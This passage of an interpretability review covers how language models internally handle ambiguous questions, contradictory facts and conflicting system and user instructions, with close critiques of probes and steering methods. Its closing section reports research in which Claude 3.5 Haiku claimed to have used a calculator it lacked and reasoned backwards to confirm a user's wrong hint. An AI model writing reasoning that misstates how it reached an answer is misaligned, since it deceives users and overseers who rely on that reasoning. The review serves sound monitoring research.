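Mistral's single coordinate is number 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found that a few coordinates of the residual stream, including 2070 in Mistral 7B, take enormous values, often thousands of times the typical size. These values occur at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation and words such as "of", and they barely depend on what the text is about. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, list two of Llama's three coordinates, 788 and 1384, as the same kind.

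This suggests another explanation, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. Suppose a coordinate has a huge value $M$ at the first token and is close to zero elsewhere. Its average over a question of $T$ tokens is then

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \approx \frac{M}{T}$$

If $M$ is 300, the average is 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token one, so the coordinate would measure the question's length. Clear questions in the data tend to be longer because each is a rewrite that adds a detail. A probe could therefore separate clear questions from ambiguous ones by length alone.

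The explanation would account for several of the findings. The coordinates would be the same for both datasets because they are fixed in the model. Their values are so large that they would differ between ambiguous and clear questions more than other coordinates do, as Zhang and colleagues observed. The signal would also appear early, because Mistral's massive activations form in layer 2, and Zhang and colleagues' probes were close to their best accuracy before layer 5.

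It isn't obvious that length alone could give 90% accuracy, because both ambiguous and clear questions vary a lot in length. Zhang and colleagues tried their probes on 1,000 mostly unambiguous trivia questions, which aren't rewrites, and the probes classed 89–98% of them as clear. But trivia questions are often long, so both explanations predict this result. It is also unclear whether Gemma's coordinate and Llama's third coordinate are massive activations. Testing a classifier that uses only the number of tokens would help settle the matter, and so would testing a probe that reads a single token instead of an average.

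The steering results need the same caution. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) replaced Mistral 7B's massive activations with their average values, and the model predicted text as well as before. So the exact values at those tokens carry almost no information that the model needs. Setting the same activations to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5 to about 26 million. Shifting such a coordinate could therefore change a model's answers by disrupting the model, whatever the coordinate represents. The steered replies that Zhang and colleagues print are fluent, so the disruption can't have been extreme.

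*FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, has a similar problem. It computes an ambiguity direction by comparing questions with and without the context that clarifies them, so the direction may partly encode the presence of extra text, as the paper acknowledges.

### Sentences with two parses

A sentence can also be ambiguous because of its grammar. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" could be what the politician signed, in which case a comma might come next, or the subject of a new clause, in which case "was" might come next. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences because the reading that seems natural at first can turn out to be wrong. They have long debated whether people hold one reading in mind or several.

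Hanna and Mueller (2024) asked the same question about language models in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, an early study of ambiguity that went beyond probes. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model, into features. They then estimated how much each feature affected the model's preference between the two continuations, using a version of gradient-based attribution, which Arora and colleagues later applied to neurons. For the sentence about the politician, the preference is $p(\text{comma}) - p(\text{was})$, so a feature with a positive effect supports the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and one with a negative effect supports the other reading.

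On the same ambiguous sentence, most of the active features supported one reading and some supported the other, so the model seems to give weight to both readings at once. Many features represented grammatical roles, such as the object of a verb, while others only detected particular words.

This account of the mechanism is partial, because the circuits for both sentence types were clearly missing important features. For sentences like the one about the politician, a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of only 0.20. But an incomplete circuit can still show that features for both readings are active. This result is more specific than a probe's classification of a sentence as ambiguous, because it identifies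 the readings.

The study's test sentences are also well matched. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" leaves only the first reading, because "rejected" needs an object, and replacing "signed" with "arrived" leaves only the second. The sentences differ by one word and are almost the same length, so a probe trained on them would have few shortcuts.

Neel Nanda's review of Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens reports a recent and much more preliminary result. On ambiguous sentences, the lens readout for Qwen 3.6 27B included Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Nobody had to train a classifier to find these tokens, so they can't come from a flaw in labelled data. But they might appear on any odd, difficult or incomplete sentence. To find out, a researcher would need to compare ambiguous sentences with equally odd ones that have a single meaning, then suppress the tokens' lens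 vectors to see whether the model becomes less likely to ask for clarification.

### Contradictory facts in the prompt

It matters where contradictory facts come from. Two documents in the prompt may disagree, the model may have learned two incompatible facts in training, or a document may contradict something the model learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studies this last case. Much of the later work adopts its idea that separate mechanisms promote rival answers and the stronger mechanism determines the output.

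Yang, Liu and colleagues studied the first case in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (September 2026). They collected 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence of six types, including false scientific claims, facts that changed over time, flawed chains of reasoning, and documents about different people with the same name. Some of these aren't strictly conflicts, because both claims can be right. For example, two diagnoses count as a "granularity conflict" if one names a syndrome and the other names the specific infection causing it.

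For each type, they paired conflicting inputs with consistent ones and trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen conflicting input a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most types, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or late layers. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest, while conflicts that take reasoning or outside knowledge to notice, such as false claims and flawed inferences, became detectable in later layers. Differences of perspective were most detectable in the middle layers. The order was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

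The order makes sense if the probes detect conflict, because harder conflicts should take more layers to work out, but it also makes sense if they detect wording. Yang and colleagues attached explicit dates to some of the statements about changing facts, and they attribute the early signal to explicit markers. For the false scientific claims, GPT-5 wrote the contradicting evidence, so a probe might detect GPT-5's style. These shortcuts should matter less if the consistent inputs closely match the conflicting ones in wording and style.

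Yang and colleagues also found that the order of the evidence strongly affects the answer. They measured how much each document contributed to Llama's answer by removing documents in different combinations and checking how much less likely the answer became. When documents described people with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total contribution, although there were about three documents per case and an equal share would be roughly a third. For granularity and perspective, the first document's share was 38% and 35%, against roughly 20% for equal shares. When the documents were shuffled, whichever came first still contributed the most. In He and colleagues' tests of conflicting constraints, by contrast, models favoured the constraint that came later. The design of a monitor therefore can't rely on models always favouring the same position.

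The bias also appeared in the model's activations. Yang and colleagues ran the model on each document separately and averaged the activations to estimate its state if it gave every document equal weight. With all the documents in the prompt, the model's actual state was shifted from this estimate towards the first document at every layer.

Steering Llama back towards the average raised its accuracy on changing facts from 19.5% to 38.7% and made its summaries draw on the documents more evenly. Much of the accuracy gain may not come from correcting the order, because an existing method that simply makes a model rely more on its context raised the same accuracy to 34.7%. On GPT-OSS-20B, steering improved accuracy on changing facts by only one point, and the existing method did slightly better.

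### Contradictory facts in the weights

If the contradiction is in the weights, the prompt contains no sign of it. To create such contradictions, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, they added a second biography that changed one fact, such as the person's university. They trained "conflicted" versions of four small models on all the biographies, and "clean" versions of the same models without the contradicting ones. Both versions receive the same prompt, such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", so its length and wording can't explain any difference in their activations.

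They used the logit lens to track uncertainty about the next word across layers for each version. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell steadily for both versions until about layer 40. It then kept falling for the clean version but rose for the conflicted version as probability moved to the rival answer. In the other three models, the two versions also diverged only near the last layers.

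This pattern suggests that the models resolve the conflict in their final layers, but the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the conflict may start earlier than it appears to. A probe might detect both facts earlier, so the depths that Yang and colleagues found with probes aren't directly comparable with these.

To find the components responsible, Pham and colleagues patched activations from the clean version into the conflicted one on the same prompt, either in one attention layer or in the 30 heads that contributed most to the second fact. They counted how often this changed the answer from the second fact to the first. They repeated the experiment with DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, some of which change over time or are disputed.

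| Model | One layer, invented facts | One layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented facts | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

In every model, the interventions worked much less well on real facts than on invented ones. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the original training data, where any of the competing answers may have appeared in many contexts, so fewer heads promote only one of them. In Llama, an average of 7.5 heads specialised in one of two invented facts, compared with 5.0 for real facts. The scoring may also have contributed, because success on invented facts required only the right first token, while for real facts the researchers compared the whole generated name. Whatever the cause,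 an intervention that resolves nearly every conflict between invented facts may fail on most conflicts between real ones.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a general conflict-resolving circuit. They selected the attention heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, 5 to 27 per model. Patching these heads changed the answer in 5–52% of cases with invented facts and 3–29% with real ones. They conclude that the models probably have no universal circuit for conflicts. More likely, separate circuits retrieve the conflicting facts, and the model gives whichever answer gets the stronger signal. They add that their search was coarse and considered only attention heads, so a shared circuit could still exist. If they are right, a monitor may have no single "conflict detected" signal to read and would have to look for two strong candidate answers instead.

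### One wrong example among eight

Examples in a prompt can also conflict. Suppose a prompt contains "5 ? 2 = 7", "6 ? 3 = 9" and "4 ? 3 = 12". The first two follow addition and the third follows multiplication. For the query "8 ? 2", addition gives 10 and multiplication gives 16.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts of this kind. They corrupted one example and left the others correct. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average across their two tasks and by 58 in the worst case. It fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time.

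This behaviour suggests that the model picks up both rules. Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each rule and found that both were readable from the early to middle layers. The probes for wrong rules stayed low when the prompt had no corrupted example, but adding one raised the probe for that example's rule well above this baseline. The baseline is useful but doesn't rule out every shortcut. For example, products are usually larger than sums, so a multiplication probe might respond to an unusually large number in the prompt.

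Jiao and colleagues also used the logit lens, after changing the prompt to ask for the rule instead of the result. Both rules became visible together, only late in the network. In the last layer shown, the correct rule had an average probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22. Without corruption, the figures were 0.53 and 0. They infer that early layers encode both rules and late layers choose between them, sometimes wrongly.

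The averages support the first half of this account better than the second. They don't show the wrong rule overtaking the correct one, which stays ahead in nearly all the late layers. The wrong rule must win on some prompts, since the model gives wrong answers, but one would have to plot those prompts separately to see when this happens. The lens results also come from a different question than the one on which the model made its errors.

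Jiao and colleagues then looked for attention heads responsible for each stage. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular examples and change their output sharply when one of those examples is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, support the correct rule less when the prompt contains a corrupted example. If these heads cause the errors, ablating them should make the model more accurate on corrupted prompts.

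Ablating the chosen heads improved accuracy, but usually not by much. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of over 10%, relative to the model's accuracy before ablation. Only two of 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads reached it. The average was about 4%, and no combination reached 2% for Qwen3-4B. Ablating random heads consistently made accuracy slightly worse, so the chosen heads seem to play some part in the errors. Most of the damage from a corrupted example must come from elsewhere, or from heads that compensate for one another.

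In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads but only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads were the same in a second task, in which the model had to learn the meanings of made-up words. Models may use some of the same late heads to choose between rules in different tasks, which would be useful for monitoring, but the evidence comes from two simple tasks.

### Separating conflict from wording, length and topic

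The main mistake in all this work is to train a probe on inputs that differ in some way besides the conflict, and then call it a conflict detector. Several controls can expose this mistake.

The easiest check on a probe is to train a classifier on the text alone, using, for example, only the length of each input or only which words it contains. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right on 94% of ordinary test requests and a classifier that only counted words was right on 83%, so the probe's advantage was 11 points. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the word counter's to 39%. The probe had therefore learned something beyond the words, but its 94% accuracy overstated how well it would handle unfamiliar phrasing.

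A second control measures how much a probe could score by using a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) worried that its probes might only be detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained a control probe on the result. Any success of the control probe has to come from position. Researchers could do the same for length by shuffling the "ambiguous" and "clear" labels among questions with the same number of tokens. If 80% of the ten-token questions were ambiguous before the shuffle, 80% still are, but the label no longer has anything to do with the content. The useful figure is the difference:

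$$\text{selectivity} = \text{AUC}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shuffled labels}}$$

A probe with an AUC of 0.95 sounds excellent, but if the control reaches 0.88, only 0.07 is left for ambiguity.

Better data can remove the length shortcut. One can lengthen an ambiguous question without clarifying it, as in "Who was the president in 1989, as far as you know?" A probe that classifies this version as clear is probably responding to length. AmbigQA also contains questions that were clear without being lengthened. They made up 425 of the 1,000 questions in the sample used in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

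For contradictory facts, each ingredient of the conflict should also appear without the conflict:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna was born in Oslo. | Anna's birthplace is Oslo. | no |
| Anna was born in Oslo. | Anna's birthplace is Rome. | yes |
| Anna was born in Oslo. | Ben's birthplace is Rome. | no |
| Anna was born in Oslo. | Ben's birthplace is Oslo. | no |

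A probe that detects two different cities will wrongly flag the third row, and one that detects two statements about the same person will wrongly flag the first. Only a probe that combines the two gets every row right. Each name and city should also appear under both labels, so that no single word predicts the label. Testing the probe on a topic it wasn't trained on, such as employers, would show whether it detects conflicts about anything other than birthplaces.

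The format of the answer can be another shortcut. For models that process images and text, *AmbiSteer* (2026) computed directions that separate responses acknowledging an ambiguity from responses that assume one interpretation. The responses were options labelled A and B, so a direction might have encoded the letter. The study checked how well the same directions separated A from B and concluded that they captured the kind of response rather than the letter.

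Once a probe passes these checks, an intervention should test a prediction specific to ambiguity. If a direction represents a missing country, adding it to the activations for "Who was the president of Russia in 1989?" should produce a question about which country the user means. Removing it from the activations for "Who was the president in 1989?" should produce an answer that assumes a country. If the output is instead a statement that the model has no real-time information, the direction probably controls refusal.

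## Detecting conflicts between instructions inside the model

Suppose a system prompt asks for replies in French and the user asks for English. A probe could detect that the instructions conflict, predict which one the reply will follow, or pick up whatever leads the model to follow one of them, such as their order. The first would distinguish this prompt from one where both ask for French. People call all three "conflict detection", but a model could represent every conflict and still choose at random which instruction to follow, or it could always follow the user without representing any conflict.

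In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied which side of a conflict prevails. They measured this in the replies of eight models, tried to predict it from activations, and then tried to change it by steering.

### Forty-one pairs and four conditions

The benchmark has 41 pairs of constraints that no reply can satisfy together. One pair sets JSON, a data format that programs read, against plain English. Others set bulleted lists against numbered ones, past tense against present tense, or an opening "Hello" against "Greetings". Each pair appears in four conditions:

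| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| A | one constraint | task only |
| B | none | one constraint and the task |
| C | one constraint | the opposing constraint and the task |
| D | no constraint | both constraints and the task |

In conditions A and B, where nothing opposes the constraint, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time, so inability explains little of their behavior in condition C, where the constraints conflict. Condition D has the same conflict, but both constraints come from the user. The experiment tests each pair of constraints both ways round. With 50 tasks, and 25 combinations of wording in condition C, this gives 114,800 prompts per model.

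Programs check the replies. The JSON checker tests whether the whole reply is valid JSON, and the tense checker compares the numbers of past-tense and present-tense verbs. These checks can be wrong. For example, if a model told to avoid the word "however" replies that it won't use "however", the word appears in the reply although the model has only mentioned it. After reading samples of replies, Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of the 41 checkers.

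The System Compliance Rate (SCR) is the share of condition C replies that satisfy the system's constraint and not the user's. A low SCR doesn't necessarily mean that a model disregards system prompts. It may just prefer the latest instruction, and the user's always comes later. The System Authority Delta (SAD) corrects for this:

$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR} - D_{\text{first}}$$

Here the SCR comes from prompts with the plainest wording, and $D_{\text{first}}$ is how often the model follows the first of the two constraints in condition D. A model that always follows the latest instruction would score 0 on both, so its SAD would be 0.

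### Three groups of models

The SCR ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 for the most compliant model. The SAD divides the eight models into three groups:

| Effect of moving a constraint to the system prompt | Models (SAD) |
|---|---|
| The model follows it more often | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Little change | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
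| The model follows it less often | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. Its prompt format has no separate place for a system prompt and joins that text to the user's message, so conditions C and D are nearly the same for this model and its SAD should be close to zero. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. But size alone can't explain the results, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did almost as badly as the small Llama.

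Mentioning a conflict was also separate from resolving it in favour of the system instruction. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict in 34% of its replies, and Gemma-4-31B in only 4%.

### Predicting the winner before the reply

For the probes, Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B because it sided with the system least often. They recorded its activations at the last token of each conflicting prompt, before it had written anything, and labelled them by the side that the reply went on to follow. They left out replies that followed both constraints or neither, and used equal numbers of the two outcomes. Then they computed three directions:

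- The difference in means, $\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{system}} - \mu_{\text{user}}$, joins the average activations of the two outcomes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each outcome, peaked at 0.81.
- The mass-mean direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, adjusts this difference for $\Sigma$, which describes how activations vary among prompts with the same outcome. It reached 0.97.
- Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, reached 0.92.

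A classifier can score above 0.50, the score for guessing, without using the activations. If Llama followed the system on 90% of the prompts for one pair of constraints and 10% for another, a classifier could be right 90% of the time just by recognising the pair. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a classifier only on each prompt's metadata, which recorded the pair, the wordings, and which way round the constraints were. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80, so the activations added 17 points to reach the probe's 0.97. Shuffling the labels brought the probe down to about 0.50, but this control can't detect the effect, because shuffling also destroys the link between the pair and the outcome.

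Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline, because the metadata classifier only adds up a separate weight for each feature. It can't learn that plain English beats JSON whichever side asks for it, since that depends on the combination of pair and order. A stronger baseline would look up the usual winner for each combination.

Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) used a baseline of this kind in *One Skill Takes Over*. They studied skills, which are files of instructions for one job a coding agent does, such as writing a bug report. They gave three small models two skills for the same job and trained a probe to predict which one would dominate the output. Guessing the usual winner for each pair and order was right 96–99% of the time, and the probe did no better. On pairs it hadn't seen, the probe didn't reliably beat always guessing the first skill, though this is a weak test with 16 pairs.

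Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes on two other models. The best scores were 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b, against metadata baselines of 0.75 and 0.77. These scores are less impressive than Llama's because the best positions were the last token of the reply for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss, where the probe may be detecting what the model has already written. A probe at the end of a reply can't show that the outcome was settled in advance, but it can still be useful for checking the reply. In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one to catch replies that break a system constraint.

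The probes for these two models didn't transfer well between categories of constraint either. Probes trained on one category and tested on another averaged 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss. Neither result is consistent with a single internal signal for "the system wins".

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes to tell successful from failed replies to single instructions, and accuracy stayed near 50% until the reply began. This doesn't rule out a readable signal before the reply, because the replies came from existing datasets and language-model text, and included deliberately incorrect ones. A model's state before a reply can't predict whether text from another source will follow the instruction. A test for advance signals needs labels based on what the model itself goes on to write, as in the study of Llama.

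### Steering Llama towards the system

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome in Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a logistic-regression probe for each pair at layer 12, averaged the four directions, and added the average to the activations while the model wrote. At the best strength, 7, the SCR rose from 0.132 to 0.530. At a strength of 5, the average direction gave an SCR of 0.395, compared with 0.11–0.26 for the four directions used separately. Averaging may cancel out what is specific to each pair and keep what they have in common.

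These figures count only the replies that a rule-based filter classed as genuine:

$$\text{genuine SCR} = \frac{\text{genuine replies that follow the system}}{\text{genuine replies}}$$

Without the filter, one setting had an SCR of 0.276, twice the unsteered rate, although 98.3% of its 768 replies were repetition loops. A loop can pass a check by accident because it contains no JSON and no numbered list.

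The filter misses some bad responses. In one example, the system instruction required present tense, and the user asked for money-saving tips in past tense. The steered model wrote that "you will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". This is fluent, but it is in the future tense and useless as advice. The checker found no past-tense verbs, so it counted the response as following the system instruction.

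Running each pair both ways round gave eight combinations, and the SCR exceeded 0.65 in six of them. Steering failed when the system instruction was to use JSON or the past tense, but succeeded when it was to use plain English (0.85) or the present tense (0.95). For these two pairs, the direction may just push Llama towards ordinary present-tense prose, whether that is the system's instruction or the user's. That can't explain the results for lists and greetings, where steering worked both ways round, so the direction probably has something to do with the system's side of the conflict.

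The evidence so far comes from only one model and four conflicts, and the comparisons included no random directions. All 41 pairs concern format, wording or style, because a program can check those, and each test is a single exchange. A conflict over what information to disclose, or one that develops over a long conversation, might work differently.

### Why a good probe can be a bad steering direction

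The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best on these four pairs at layer 12. When used for steering, it reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

A made-up activation with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be $x = s + n$, where $s$ is 1 if the model will follow the system instruction and −1 if it will follow the user's, and $n$ is an irrelevant quantity between −5 and 5, such as the formality of the prompt. Let the second coordinate be $y = n$. Reading $x$ alone works badly, because $x = 3$ could mean $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, or $s = -1$ and $n = 4$. Subtracting $y$ from $x$ gives $s$ exactly. The best direction for reading $s$ is therefore $(1, -1)$, even though $y$ by itself contains no information about $s$.

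On average, the two outcomes differ only in $x$, so the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$. If later layers choose the winner from $x$, a push of length 1 along $(1, 0)$ shifts $x$ by 1. The same push along $(1, -1)$ shifts $x$ by 0.71 and also changes the apparent formality of the prompt. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, and a probe can use many of them to cancel noise. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the mass-mean direction and the difference in means averaged 0.022 across layers, so the two were almost perpendicular. At that similarity, a push of length 7 along the mass-mean direction moves the activation by about 0.15 along the difference in means.

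Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report steering with the difference in means, so their results don't test this explanation directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, do test it, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They tried a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where a small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects heavily for noise and a large one gives nearly the plain difference in means. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best one for reading. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the effect that the difference in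 means had. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective in the main experiment, but the reading direction did clearly worse when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

A second reason is that most changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) estimated that in four models a typical activation has only about 23 to 47 directions that substantially affect the output, out of several thousand, and that these directions vary with the context. A probe can easily find a direction outside this set. Restricting the probes to responsive directions improved steering by 17–118% and made detection only about 3% worse. Neither of these papers studied conflicting instructions, but both give a reason to test a conflict probe by intervention before assuming that its direction can be used to steer the model.

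### Competing instructions in "Who is In Charge?"

The Llama probe predicts which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. It can't show whether the model internally represents the conflict itself, because all of the probe's training prompts contained one. A probe for detecting conflict would also need matching prompts whose two instructions are compatible.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to measure detection and resolution separately, also in Llama-3.1-8B. In some prompts, the system and user instructions conflicted. For example, one asked for at least ten sentences and the other for fewer than five. Other prompts put both constraints in the user's message and attributed one to a large majority of professionals and the other to a minority. Zeng's probes predicted whether the reply would follow the higher-ranking constraint, the other one or neither, with an AUC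 above 0.89. Zeng interprets this as the model encoding conflicts early, but these probes too predict only the outcome, and the study had no metadata baseline.

To detect conflicts between two constraints, Zeng used another calculation, adding up how much each constraint's tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to the logit of the reply's first token. Zeng counted the conflict as detected if one constraint raised this logit and the other lowered it.

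| | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Higher-ranking constraint had the larger effect, among detected conflicts | 10.9% | 71.7% |

Zeng concludes that the model detects system–user conflicts more strongly but resolves them inconsistently, while it reliably favours the majority. "Inconsistently" has to mean "not according to the official ranking" here. The user's constraint had the larger effect in 89% of the detected system–user conflicts, which is a fairly consistent preference for the user. (The paper describes the bottom row as a share of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be a share of all prompts when only 16.4% had a detected conflict.)

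Opposite effects on one token are also weak evidence that the model has detected a conflict. An instruction to reply in French might lower the score of "The" and an instruction to reply in English might raise it, even if no part of the model represents the conflict. If two instructions differ about length, both may make the same first word more likely, so this method would miss the conflict. An abstract of the same work gives 17% instead of 25.6% for system–user conflicts, so the exact figure is uncertain.

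Zeng also tried to make the model favor the system instruction by steering with the difference between the average activations for majority prompts and system–user prompts. When the system instruction was to use fewer than five words and the user instruction was to use more than thirty, steering shortened the answers. It also shortened them when the instructions were swapped. Zeng interprets this as the direction making the model follow instructions more closely regardless of who gives them, but the test used only one question, and the direction may simply have made the answers shorter.

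### Looking for what decides the outcome

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested one possible cause by changing how much each instruction contributed through the attention heads. They selected the heads through which the user's instruction affected the first token more than the system's instruction did. In those heads, they scaled up the vectors copied from the system's instruction and scaled down the ones from the user's. On one set of simple prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system's instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

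Which instruction the model follows therefore depends on the relative strength of these contributions. The experiment does not show why the user's contribution is stronger to begin with. Weakening the user's instruction enough is also much like deleting it, and a model with only one instruction left would presumably follow it.

Sometimes the cause is easier to find in the prompt. In Razmara and colleagues' experiments, each skill had six rules and a worked example. Most of the rules in a pair of skills were compatible, yet in 45–78% of outputs the model followed all the rules that only one skill contained and none that only the other did. The worked examples mattered most. When the researchers left an example in only one of the two skills, five of the six models they tested followed that skill in 67–93% of these one-sided outputs. A probe trained on the original prompts might have predicted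 perfectly which skill the model would follow without revealing the effect of the examples.

Steering also worked here, although the probe had done no better than simple guesses on new pairs. A direction computed from the other 15 jobs reversed 38–49% of the takeovers, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 3%. Steering rarely made a model follow both skills.

### When a request meets a trained disposition

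A user's request can also conflict with a disposition the model learned in training. Anthropic researchers studied such a case in a preliminary note from November 2025, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong option.

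To check whether the statement changed which answer the model treated as true, the researchers used a feature that is normally active on correct options. It was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still had the information it needed.

The interference had to begin before the model selected an option. Normally, certain attention heads find the correct option and copy its letter forward. If a late layer had reversed the choice, these heads would still have attended to the correct option, but they often attended to the wrong one.

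The researchers traced this to pairs of features that raise or lower the match between a head's query and a position's key. In ordinary questions, a query feature for needing an answer combined with the "correct answer" key feature to raise attention to the right option. Under harm pressure, a query feature for refusing and offering an alternative combined with key features for harmful content to lower that attention. Suppose the correct option would normally score 5 and the wrong one 2. If the correct option is also the more dangerous one, harm features might subtract 4 from its score and only 0.5 from the other's. The wrong option would then score higher, 1.5 to 1, and the head would copy its letter.

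Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out this step, where the conflict seems to be resolved in this case. In support of this account, suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

The harm features were harder to control. Suppressing the identified harm feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm through many features across several layers, so suppressing one isn't enough. They also found that parts of the activation that their features couldn't describe interacted with the refusal feature.

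The base model, before assistant training, still answered every question correctly under the same pressure. It is unknown whether that training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already used elsewhere.

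## Checking written reasoning against internal computation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text seems the easiest way to look for which rule a model applied or why it favoured one instruction over another, but the text is good evidence only if the written steps contributed to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls such text a boon for safety researchers, though, as the title indicates, it may leave things out.

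### An explanation written after the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds does not match its traced computation. After answering "95" to 36+59, it described carrying the one, but its attribution graph for the bare sum contains no such step. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so it is unlikely that the model switches to carrying the one in conversation.

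Haiku wrote this explanation after answering, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before the answer could help, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. After writing "the state is Texas", a model can use the written word "Texas" to find the capital, but it might have worked out "Austin" before writing anything.

### One square root and two cosines

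Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of reasoning that Haiku wrote before answering. One problem required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched a calculation the model performed.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could have missed something, such as a tendency to favour values near 1 or −1 because cosines are often close to them.

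In the last case, the problem involved the same cosine, multiplied by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Haiku working backwards, combining the user's 4 with the 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so the reasoning seemed to confirm the user's answer. The actual cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

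Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this account. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

Anyone can run this last test on a commercial model, since it doesn't require access to activations. But it works only for influences the tester has thought of, and Lindsey and colleagues already suspected the hint when they began. Their graphs also don't show why the model used the hint, because the method holds attention fixed.

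### Valid, used and complete

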